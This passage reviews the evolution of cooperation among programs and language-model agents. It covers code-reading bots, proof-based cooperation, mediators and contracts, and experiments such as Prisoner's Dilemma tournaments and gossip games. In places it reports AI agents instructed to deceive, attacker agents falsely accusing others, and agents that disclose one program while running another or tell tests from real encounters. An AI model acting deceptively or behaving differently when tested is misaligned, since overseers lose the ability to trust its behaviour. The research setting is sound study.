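Taylor and Nowak's reputation model has the same matrix when q = 1, because discriminators that always know their partner's record never help a defector. Reputation depends on information from earlier encounters, whereas an agent that can read its partner's code can tell what the partner will do in the current one, so CliqueBot works even in a game played only once.

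Two CliqueBots are in equilibrium because if either player switched to a program with different code, the other would defect, and the switcher would earn at most 0 instead of 2. CliqueBot can also spread from very small numbers. If x is its share of a well-mixed population and the rest always defect, it earns 2x and defectors earn 0. A single CliqueBot earns the same as the defectors, but two copies that sometimes meet earn more. Growth is slow at first, since the replicator equation gives a rate of 2x²(1 − x), or about 0.0002 when x is 1%.

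Partners still meet at random, so partner assortment is zero. CliqueBots receive x more helpful acts per encounter than defectors and also give x more, so Queller's r is 1. CliqueBot therefore fits the help version of the reduction claim exactly. It resembles a greenbeard gene, but unlike a greenbeard's label, CliqueBot's can't appear without the helpful behaviour, because the label is the code that produces it. This assumes that the disclosed code is the code that runs.

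CliqueBot also avoids the drift toward unconditional cooperation that undermines tit-for-tat. CliqueBots defect against an unconditional cooperator because its code differs from theirs, so it earns −1 among them and selection removes it.

The same strictness makes CliqueBot fragile. Two programs that differ only by an extra space or a renamed variable defect against each other. If ten such versions are equally common, each instance meets its own version a tenth of the time and earns 0.2 on average instead of 2. If 60% of the population uses one version and 40% another, they earn 1.2 and 0.8 respectively, so the common version drives out the rare one even if the rare one is an improvement. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques.

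### Cooperation based on proof

A program could instead simulate its partner to predict its move, but two programs that simulate each other may never finish. Barasz and colleagues avoid this with FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its partner will cooperate with it and otherwise defects. As long as FairBot's logic proves only true statements, no defector can exploit it.

When two FairBots meet, each seems to need proof that the other will cooperate before it can cooperate. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, resolves this circularity. By this theorem, if a suitable formal system can prove that a statement is true if it is provable, then the system can prove the statement.

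Let A mean that the first FairBot cooperates and B that the second does. By design, a proof of A makes the second cooperate and a proof of B makes the first cooperate, so a proof of "A and B" would make both A and B true. The formal system can establish this from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove "A and B". Each FairBot then finds the proof it needs and cooperates. This works even if the two programs are written in different languages.

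FairBot cooperates with unconditional cooperators, so they can replace it by chance, as they can replace tit-for-tat. Barasz and colleagues also describe PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its partner would defect against an unconditional defector. PrudentBot therefore cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against unconditional cooperators. If PrudentBots make up 10% of a population and FairBots nearly all the rest, a rare unconditional cooperator earns 1.7 while a FairBot earns 2. By exploiting unconditional cooperators, PrudentBots stop them from spreading and so protect the population from the defectors that would follow.

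*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studied competition between eight programs, using payoffs that match the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. One was DupocBot, a version of FairBot that searches only for proofs up to a set length. Under replicator dynamics, every simulated population reached full cooperation, although mutual defection was also an equilibrium. In some populations only DupocBot survived, but in most it coexisted with two other programs, one of which always cooperates.

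DupocBot may also have to prove that a partner's own search for a proof will fail, and such a proof can exceed DupocBot's length limit. Duclaux and colleagues describe a partner that certainly cooperates with DupocBot, but whether DupocBot can prove this and cooperate in return depends on an open question in logic.

### Cooperation based on similarity

A less demanding remedy is to tell each agent only how different its partner is. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), each program cooperates if the reported difference is no greater than its threshold. In one example, the reported difference is the gap between the two programs' thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. The payoffs are again those of the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, apart from a constant.

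If both thresholds are 1, the reported difference never exceeds either one, so both programs always cooperate. If one owner lowers its program's threshold to 0.9, the gap is 0.1, so that program defects 20% of the time and its partner 10%. The owner saves 0.2 in costs but loses 0.3 in benefits. In this example, cooperation is an equilibrium only if b is at least 2c, which is a stricter condition than CliqueBot's. However, a small difference between the programs reduces cooperation slightly instead of ending it.

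The rule is hard to learn from scratch. When Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks against each other in a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma, the networks generally ended in mutual defection. A network benefits from using the difference report only if its partner uses it too. Similarly, André and Nolfi's robots gained nothing from partial reciprocity. When Oesterheld's team first trained each network to cooperate with copies of itself and defect against random policies, 26 of 28 pairs later reached partial cooperation.

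Transparency can also support unfair outcomes. When players can read each other's full code, one player can submit a program that defects unless the other accepts an unequal split, and the other may do best to accept. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a suitable similarity measure avoids such outcomes in games such as the donation game, where the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff.

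### Mediators and payment contracts

Mediators and contracts are two further mechanisms outside Nowak's five rules. Tewolde and colleagues define a mediator as a trusted third party to which players can delegate their decisions. It acts for them according to a public plan that depends on which players have delegated. In a contract, players agree to payments between themselves that depend on what each does. These payments redistribute gains without changing the total.

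A mediator can cooperate for its clients if both players delegate and defect for them otherwise. Two players who delegate earn b − c each, and a player who delegates earns 0 against a defector. The payoff matrix is the same as CliqueBot's because clients, like CliqueBots, help only each other. Delegating is never worse than defecting independently. The mediator checks only whether players have delegated, so their programs can differ in every other way. Mediation still works through assortment in help received. If the benefits went to random individuals, clients would give up c to help others without receiving more help than anyone else, and would do worse than defectors.

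A contract can work differently. Suppose that everyone must pay 1.5 to any partner who cooperates. With b = 3 and c = 1, the payoffs become

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2 | 0.5 |
| Player defects | 1.5 | 0 |

Cooperating now yields 0.5 more than defecting whatever the partner does, because the payment of 1.5 exceeds the cost of 1. In a well-mixed population, both types meet the same share of cooperators, so they receive b equally often. Cooperators would keep their advantage even if every b went to a random individual.

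It is simpler to say that a compulsory contract turns cooperation into an act that repays the actor than to count the payment as help. Defenders of the reduction claim could still call it help, since it costs one player and benefits another, and cooperators receive more payments and would lose their advantage if the payments went to random individuals. But the contract compels these payments, so they are part of the rules of the game and no longer a behaviour that selection could remove. The case therefore contradicts the broad claim that all cooperation needs assortment, but not the claim limited to strong altruism.

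Assortment returns when contracts are voluntary. If two signers meet, the contract applies and both cooperate. If a signer meets someone who refuses to sign, they play the original game and both defect. Signers earn 2 from each other and 0 from refusers, so the matrix is again CliqueBot's. Signers keep their word because of the payments, and refusers receive no help because the contract applies only if both players sign.

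Tewolde and colleagues cite a result that unilateral commitments to make payments do not produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This is one reason later schemes require players to accept a contract before it takes effect. Tewolde and colleagues prove that mediation and contracts can both support mutual cooperation in equilibrium, but it is also an equilibrium for everyone to refuse the contract and defect. Unlike tit-for-tat, both mechanisms require enforcement, and contracts also require a gain that one player can transfer to another.

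### Checking that the code is real

All the programs that read code fail if an agent can disclose one program and run another. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that if each player can always switch to a program that acts differently but looks the same to its partner, the only stable outcomes in pure strategies are those of the original game. In the donation game, the only such outcome is mutual defection. Testing an agent doesn't solve the problem if the agent can tell a test from a real encounter.

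Partial information about a partner's identity can be enough for cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues varied how much of the uncertainty about that identity a signal removed. Each program cooperated if it assigned a high enough probability to its partner being a program it would cooperate with. When the required probability was 80% and the signal reflected behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection if the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty. At 48%, full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. When the required probability was 50%, removing 14% of the uncertainty was enough for full cooperation.

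Imperfect checking has a similar threshold. Suppose CliqueBots detect a false disclosure with probability v. An impostor that shows CliqueBot's code but defects earns b(1 − v), so v takes the place of q and must exceed c/b. If each check costs s, the threshold rises to (c + s)/b, as it did for discriminators who pay to look up records.

With reputation, checking partners had a worse consequence, because unconditional helpers avoided the payoff loss from checking and spread. Readable code can prevent this. If the check is part of CliqueBot's own code, a version that omits it has different code, so the other CliqueBots don't help it. With s = 0.5, CliqueBots earn 1.5 from each other, while the version that avoids the 0.5 loss earns nothing from them. FairBots would not exclude such a version, because they check only whether a partner will cooperate.

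Inspecting another agent can also take a lot of computation. Duclaux and colleagues call the proof searches finite but impractical, and they proved what their programs would do instead of running them. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that if two neural networks were to inspect each other, at least one would have to take in a model with as many parameters as itself, whereas most successful models are far larger than their inputs. Short programs are easier to inspect, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found that language models can often predict from the code alone whether a strategy will keep cooperating.

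### Changing identity

Mechanisms that rely on past conduct have a different weakness, because a software agent can drop a bad record by taking a new name. If discriminators know a partner's record 80% of the time, but defectors have changed their names in 60% of those cases, the effective q is 0.32, just below the threshold of 1/3 for b = 3 and c = 1.

A fee for each new identity can restore the deterrent. Suppose that records are otherwise complete and that discriminators help newcomers. A defector that pays a fee f for a new name before every encounter earns b − f each time, while an established discriminator earns b − c, so the defector earns less if f exceeds c. With b = 3, c = 1 and f = 1.2, the defector earns 1.8 per encounter and the discriminator earns 2. An honest newcomer pays the fee only once, but is still at a disadvantage if it expects few encounters.

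Copying also makes it unclear which agents should inherit a record. If every copy of a trusted agent inherits its record, an owner can give one of them new instructions to defect, and the record becomes a poor guide to what that copy will do. Withholding the record from all copies would force reliable agents to rebuild their reputations whenever their operators restart them.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) distinguish "thin" identity, which connects an AI's actions to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which picks out a lasting agent with coherent goals. They propose that AI agents act through registered companies that have identifiable human owners, hold property and sign each action with a digital certificate. An agent that abandoned its company to escape a bad record would lose the company's money and computing power, which would work like a large fee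 for changing identity. The agents controlling a company would also have reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals. Arbel and colleagues do not expect voluntary adoption to be enough, so the scheme would need legal mandates.

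## Experiments with populations of language-model agents

Researchers have tested several of these mechanisms on agents run by large language models, which read a description of a game and reply with a move. These agents may cooperate for different reasons. They may work out from the rules that cooperating will earn them more. Cooperative agents may earn more than the others, so people copy them more often. Or the agents may repeat habits from their training text, which includes decades of writing about the Prisoner's Dilemma. The reduction claim is about selection, so it applies directly only to experiments in which successful agents replace unsuccessful ones.

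### The donor game and biased copying

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes, was an early experiment with selection. As Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) describe it in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, agents played a repeated donation game over ten generations. The better-performing half survived each generation, and new agents wrote strategies after getting advice from the survivors. Cooperation rose among agents that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those that used GPT-4o, and did not rise reliably among those that used Gemini 1.5. Each model played only against itself, as Tewolde and colleagues point out, so selection acted on written strategies and not on models.

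Selection may not explain these changes. If a model tends to make strategies more cooperative when it rewrites them, cooperation will rise even if the surviving half is chosen at random. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged that they could not rule this out. Such a bias would resemble the one in Cohen and colleagues' model, where agents adopt cooperation more readily than defection.

Pilgrim and colleagues show how to separate selection from biased copying, although their agents solved arithmetic problems rather than playing a cooperation game. The twenty agents all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their standing instructions. When an agent went bankrupt, a new agent with a rewritten copy of a successful agent's instructions replaced it. The agents had no memory and never learned how the market paid them, so they could not plan for it. In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy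 rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In a market that charged for answer length, accuracy fell to 10%.

When the researchers removed and copied agents at random in control runs, accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. The increase was not statistically significant with ten runs, but it suggests that rewriting alone could account for about half of the improvement in the first market. The same control in a donor game would show how much of a rise in cooperation comes from selection.

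The later *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* extends such comparisons to newer models from several companies, and *Not a Monolith* (2026) reports that cooperation among leading Chinese models differs by laboratory.

### Six agents, four games

Tewolde and colleagues compared mechanisms by running the same agents under each of them. The agents used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash with and without a reasoning step. The researchers told each agent to maximise its own points and gave the moves neutral labels. Every combination of agents played three times, producing more than 50,000 decisions.

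The Prisoner's Dilemma was a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, plus a baseline of 1 for each player. In the public goods game, three players could contribute to a pot that grew by half before they shared it equally. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each named a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differed, both players earned the lower price, plus 2 for the player who named it and minus 2 for the other, so each gained by slightly undercutting the other. In the trust game, an investor decided whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decided whether to share the returns.

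Under repetition, agents kept the same partner, with an 80% chance of another round, and saw the last three rounds. Under reputation, they got a random new partner each round and saw that partner's recent moves. A fuller version also showed how the partner's earlier partners had behaved. Under mediation and contracts, each agent proposed a mediator or a contract, and the agents voted and then played under the winning proposal.

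A theorem in the paper shows that if some outcome gives every player more than an equilibrium of the original game does, mediation and contracts can sustain that outcome in a subgame perfect equilibrium. Repetition and the fuller version of reputation can do the same if another round is likely enough. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, following the strategy remains each player's best choice even after someone has departed from it.

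The proof for repetition relies on a threat to stop cooperating for good after any defection. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the threat deters defection if w, the chance of another round, is above 1/2, the same threshold as for tit-for-tat. At w = 0.8, a defector gains 1 at once and loses an average of 4 later. Even if partners remember only three rounds, the loss is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95, which is still more than the gain.

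The simpler version of reputation has a weaker guarantee because its records do not show whether a refusal to cooperate was justified. Cooperation can still be an equilibrium, but it may depend on threats that nobody would gain by carrying out.

The table gives average payoffs on the scale where 0 is universal defection and 1 is full cooperation.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average | Average after selection |
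|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, simple | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, fuller | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts had the highest average mainly because of the public goods game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they did no better than mediation, and in the trust game repetition did best. Voting helped both contracts and mediation, since one good proposal was often enough for everybody. Mediation did worse partly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the mediator that had won the vote.

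### What selection changed

The last column shows the results of replicator dynamics that began with equal shares of the six agents, none of which learned during the process. GPT-4o, which selection removed when there was no mechanism, also did worst under mediation, averaging 0.24 compared with 0.87 for the reasoning version of Gemini. This time, the population that remained after its removal cooperated fully.

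Tit-for-tat must make up a quarter of the population to spread when b = 2, c = 1 and w = 0.8, according to the formula given earlier for reciprocity. If most of the six agents return cooperation, the equal starting shares put them well above that threshold. The result for repetition therefore shows that reciprocity can win once it is common, but not that it could spread from a few agents.

Reputation has no figure in the last column because replicator dynamics requires the payoff each agent earns against each other agent. Under repetition, researchers can measure that payoff by having just the two agents play each other. But what Claude earns from GPT-5.2 under reputation depends on how both have treated everyone else, and therefore on who else is in the population. The researchers would have had to run the games again for each new mixture of agents. Theorists can avoid this in models with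 simple strategies, because they can calculate everyone's reputation for any mixture.

### Why reputation did worst

The agents made poor use of one another's records. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record yet. This comparison is imperfect, because agents lacked records only in the first round, and cooperation may have declined afterwards for other reasons. The agents defected 80–100% of the time against partners who had just defected. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that when partners keep changing, a few defectors can spoil everyone's interactions.

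The agents' written reasoning supports this. Under reputation, 58% of explanations mentioned uncertainty about what others would do, and reciprocity did not appear as a reason. Giving agents more information about their partners' partners lowered the average score, although in theory it should help them tell a justified refusal from an unjustified one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with simple records, raising the chance of another round from 70% to 90% lowered the score from 0.54 to 0.32, even though a good reputation should be worth more when more rounds are likely.

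The agents could use records when they gave up less by cooperating. In a stag hunt added for comparison, average payoffs were 3.67 out of 5 with no mechanism, 4.79 with repetition and 4.96 with simple reputation.

### Gossip among strangers

Reputation worked much better in an experiment that let agents describe one another's behaviour in words. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had agents play a donation game in random pairs that never met twice. After each encounter, the recipient could send everyone a message about the donor, in one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism. The table shows how often donors chose to help in the version without a fixed end.

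| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |

Each group in the gossip study used a single model, whereas the CoopEval groups were mixed, so comparing the two studies does not show that words work better than records. Within the gossip study, though, cooperation dropped sharply when agents could send only a 1 or a 0, unless they had agreed on what the digits meant, and several models did worse even then.

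No agents were replaced in this experiment, so the effect came from their decisions and not from selection. Zhu and colleagues show that gossip can sustain cooperation among self-interested agents if they value each later round at least c/b times as much as the one before. If the game has a known last round, such agents should never help. Refusing in the last round has no later consequences, so they have no reason to help in the round before, and so on back to the first. The reasoning models mostly defected when the game had a fixed end, as this argument predicts, even with gossip, but some chat models kept cooperating. Vallinder and Hughes's game also had a fixed end, so the cooperation they found cannot have been an equilibrium among selfish agents.

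Gossip was free in this study. Given Suzuki and Kimura's results on costly reporting, the cooperation may not last among agents whose owners pay for every message.

### How models judge a donor

Language models may also judge behaviour on behalf of people. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, gave 21 models 43,200 short descriptions of someone who helped or refused to help another person. The models were told whether the recipient had a good reputation and had to call the donor good or bad. All but one broadly agreed that helping a recipient with a good reputation was good and refusing was bad.

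Most models approved of helping recipients with bad reputations but differed on whether refusing to help them was acceptable, which puts their judgements between image scoring and simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. Nearly all the models also judged donors somewhat differently depending on the gender and cultural background that the names suggested.

The researchers then simulated 100 individuals who followed one of three simple strategies and copied those who earned more. The benefit of cooperation was five times its cost, and the language models supplied only the norm. With public reputations, cooperation reached about 96% under norms near stern judging, 75% near simple standing and 51% near image scoring. When individuals formed private opinions, cooperation fell almost to zero under Llama 3.3's norm but stayed at a moderate level under Claude 3.5 Haiku's,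 which is close to image scoring.

Prompts can change these judgements, though not always usefully. Telling the tested models to maximise cooperation moved them toward image scoring, which produces less cooperation than simple standing when reputations are public. Wei and colleagues found that, in groups of players, current models are too forgiving to reliably prevent exploitation in the long run.

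### Agents that write programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner studied agents that submit programs and can read each other's code. They first asked 12 models to read 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84% of the time when they also scrambled every other name in the code. The model was therefore not just recognising famous strategies by name.

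In the main experiment, agents using Kimi K2 wrote programs for two games. Some had instructions to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting others, and some to use deception where it helped. Both agents in a pair submitted programs at each of ten stages, and between stages each could study its opponent's last program and the results.

The two games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid that contains coins in each player's colour. A player gains 1 by collecting a coin of its own colour and loses 2 when the opponent takes one, so cooperating means leaving the opponent's coins alone.

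Under replicator dynamics on the average payoffs, a population of cooperative agents was stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and so was a population of deceptive ones. In the Coin Game, plain payoff maximisers took over from every starting mixture. The researchers suggest that cooperation did better in the Prisoner's Dilemma because programs like tit-for-tat are effective and easy to write, whereas the Coin Game also requires spatial reasoning. Over time, the programs became simpler in the Prisoner's Dilemma and mostly more complex in the Coin Game.

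These labels describe the agents' instructions, not their moves. A population of deceptive agents may cooperate often if every opponent retaliates, so its stability does not show that defection prevailed.

Reading opponents' code also mattered less than the theory of program equilibrium suggests. The submitted programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. Later programs relied more on the history of play, although about 90% still responded in some way to the opponent's previous program. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents therefore mostly settled on direct reciprocity rather than on programs like CliqueBot, which cooperate based on the opponent's code.

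### Tournaments against classic strategies

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered language models in seven evolutionary tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Six had 24 players, with two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. Play ran for five phases. In each phase, every player played every other player, and strategies with higher scores per move got more copies in the next phase. The table shows three tournaments with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini.

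| Chance that a match ends after each round | Gemini's cooperation rate | GPT's cooperation rate | Gemini copies at the end | GPT copies at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% | 2 | 3 |
| 25% | 77% | 87% | 2 | 2 |
| 75% | 2% | 96% | 16 | 0 |

With Axelrod's payoffs, reciprocity can sustain cooperation only if the chance of another round is at least one half. The chance was higher than that in the first two tournaments and lower in the third. In that last tournament, Gemini stopped cooperating, while GPT cooperated even more and died out.

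Payne and Alloui-Cros call the 25% setting an equilibrium "sweet spot" because no strategy gained or lost a copy. But their method rounds to whole copies, so a strategy with two copies had to score about 12% above the average to gain one or 13% below it to lose one. Smaller differences in score didn't change the number of copies. They also ran each tournament only once.

The final tournament began with 20 players, four each of Gemini, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, a strategy that guesses its opponent's type, and random play. The three language models cooperated 93–96% of the time, and Gemini and the guessing strategy finished with the most copies, six each. The researchers take Gemini's high rate as a sign that it adapted to more sophisticated opponents. A simpler explanation is that its opponents cooperated more. Gemini cooperated only 9% of the time after a partner exploited it, not much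 more than the 3% in the earlier tournament with a 10% chance of ending.

### Reasoning or habit

One way to tell reasoning from habit is to change the incentives and keep the wording nearly the same. By this test, Gemini 2.5 Flash took account of how long a match was likely to last, but GPT-4o mini did not. The reasoning models in the gossip study also responded to whether the game had a fixed end. The evidence for reasoning is weaker in CoopEval. When the chance of another round changed, the agents' cooperation hardly changed under repetition, and under reputation it changed in the opposite direction to the incentive.

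Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memorised text could not have helped much in their tournaments, because matches ended at random and no literature existed on playing against other language models. However, their prompts used the standard payoffs, and one of GPT's explanations refers to the Prisoner's Dilemma by name, so it could draw on well-known advice about the game. Tewolde and colleagues removed such names but still suspect that familiarity helped their agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Their figures only partly support this, because scores under repetition and both kinds of reputation were higher in the trust game.

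A failure to cooperate can also come from how a model interprets its task. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) found that a short reminder to maximise the total over all rounds made several reasoning models more likely to return cooperation. The models already had this ability, so their earlier behaviour was not evidence against it.

While the game stays the same, an agent that returns help out of habit earns as much as one that has calculated the benefit, so selection favours neither. The two fare differently when conditions change, as GPT-4o mini did when matches became short.

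### Whether cooperators received more help

Partner assortment cannot explain the results in CoopEval, the tournaments or the gossip study, because agents either met at random or met everyone. Assortment could arise if agents chose their partners. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) notes that in earlier models with simpler agents, cooperators interacted more with one another when individuals could change their connections.

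Assortment in help received is harder to check, because the studies mainly report payoffs and how often agents cooperated. For CoopEval's Prisoner's Dilemma, the two can be combined. Each helpful act costs 1 and gives 2, and everyone has a baseline of 1, so

help received = (payoff − 1 + help given)/2

Without a mechanism, GPT-4o helped about half the time and earned 0.72, so it received roughly 0.11 helpful acts per game. The other five agents hardly ever helped and earned 1.17 on average, so they received about 0.09. GPT-4o received almost no more help than the others, and selection removed it, as the reduction claim predicts. Doing the same calculation for the repetition mechanism, using each agent's cooperation rate, would show whether the agents that spread received more help.

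In the tournaments, Gemini, GPT and Claude models all helped cooperative partners more than exploitative ones, but by very different amounts. Jung and colleagues define a "conditional cooperation drop" as how much less often an agent cooperates after its partner has exploited it than after both have cooperated. From Payne and Alloui-Cros's figures, this drop was 0.96 for Gemini and 0.84 for GPT-4o mini when matches had a 10% chance of ending. In the final tournament, it was 0.90 for Gemini, 0.52 for GPT and 0.36 for Claude.

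Jung and colleagues also measure a "reputation gradient", the difference between how often an agent helps strangers with high and low reputations. This comes closer to measuring assortment in help received. But the experimenters assign the reputations, so the gradient shows only that an agent treats strangers differently according to reputation. Cooperators would benefit from this only if they had the better reputations.

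The gossip study provides the most direct evidence. When Zhu and colleagues added an agent that always defected and sent no messages, the others helped it less and less as reports about it spread. The researchers also added pairs of attackers who never helped, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most models, the regular agents still earned more than the attackers. If all payoffs come from giving and receiving help, the regular agents must have received enough more help than the attackers to outweigh what they gave up by helping. That is Fletcher and Doebeli's condition, although the experiment did not include selection.

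CoopEval's stag hunt results support the limit on the reduction claim discussed earlier. With no mechanism and no information about partners, replicator dynamics raised the average payoff from 3.67 to the maximum of 5. Hunting stag spread because enough agents already did it to give it the higher payoff, without anyone having to direct help toward cooperators.

Agents reached nearly full cooperation after selection under both repetition and contracts, but possibly for different reasons. Researchers could apply the earlier test to the recorded moves, recalculating payoffs as if the benefit of each helpful act had gone to a random agent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperators should then lose their payoff advantage under repetition but could keep it under a contract.
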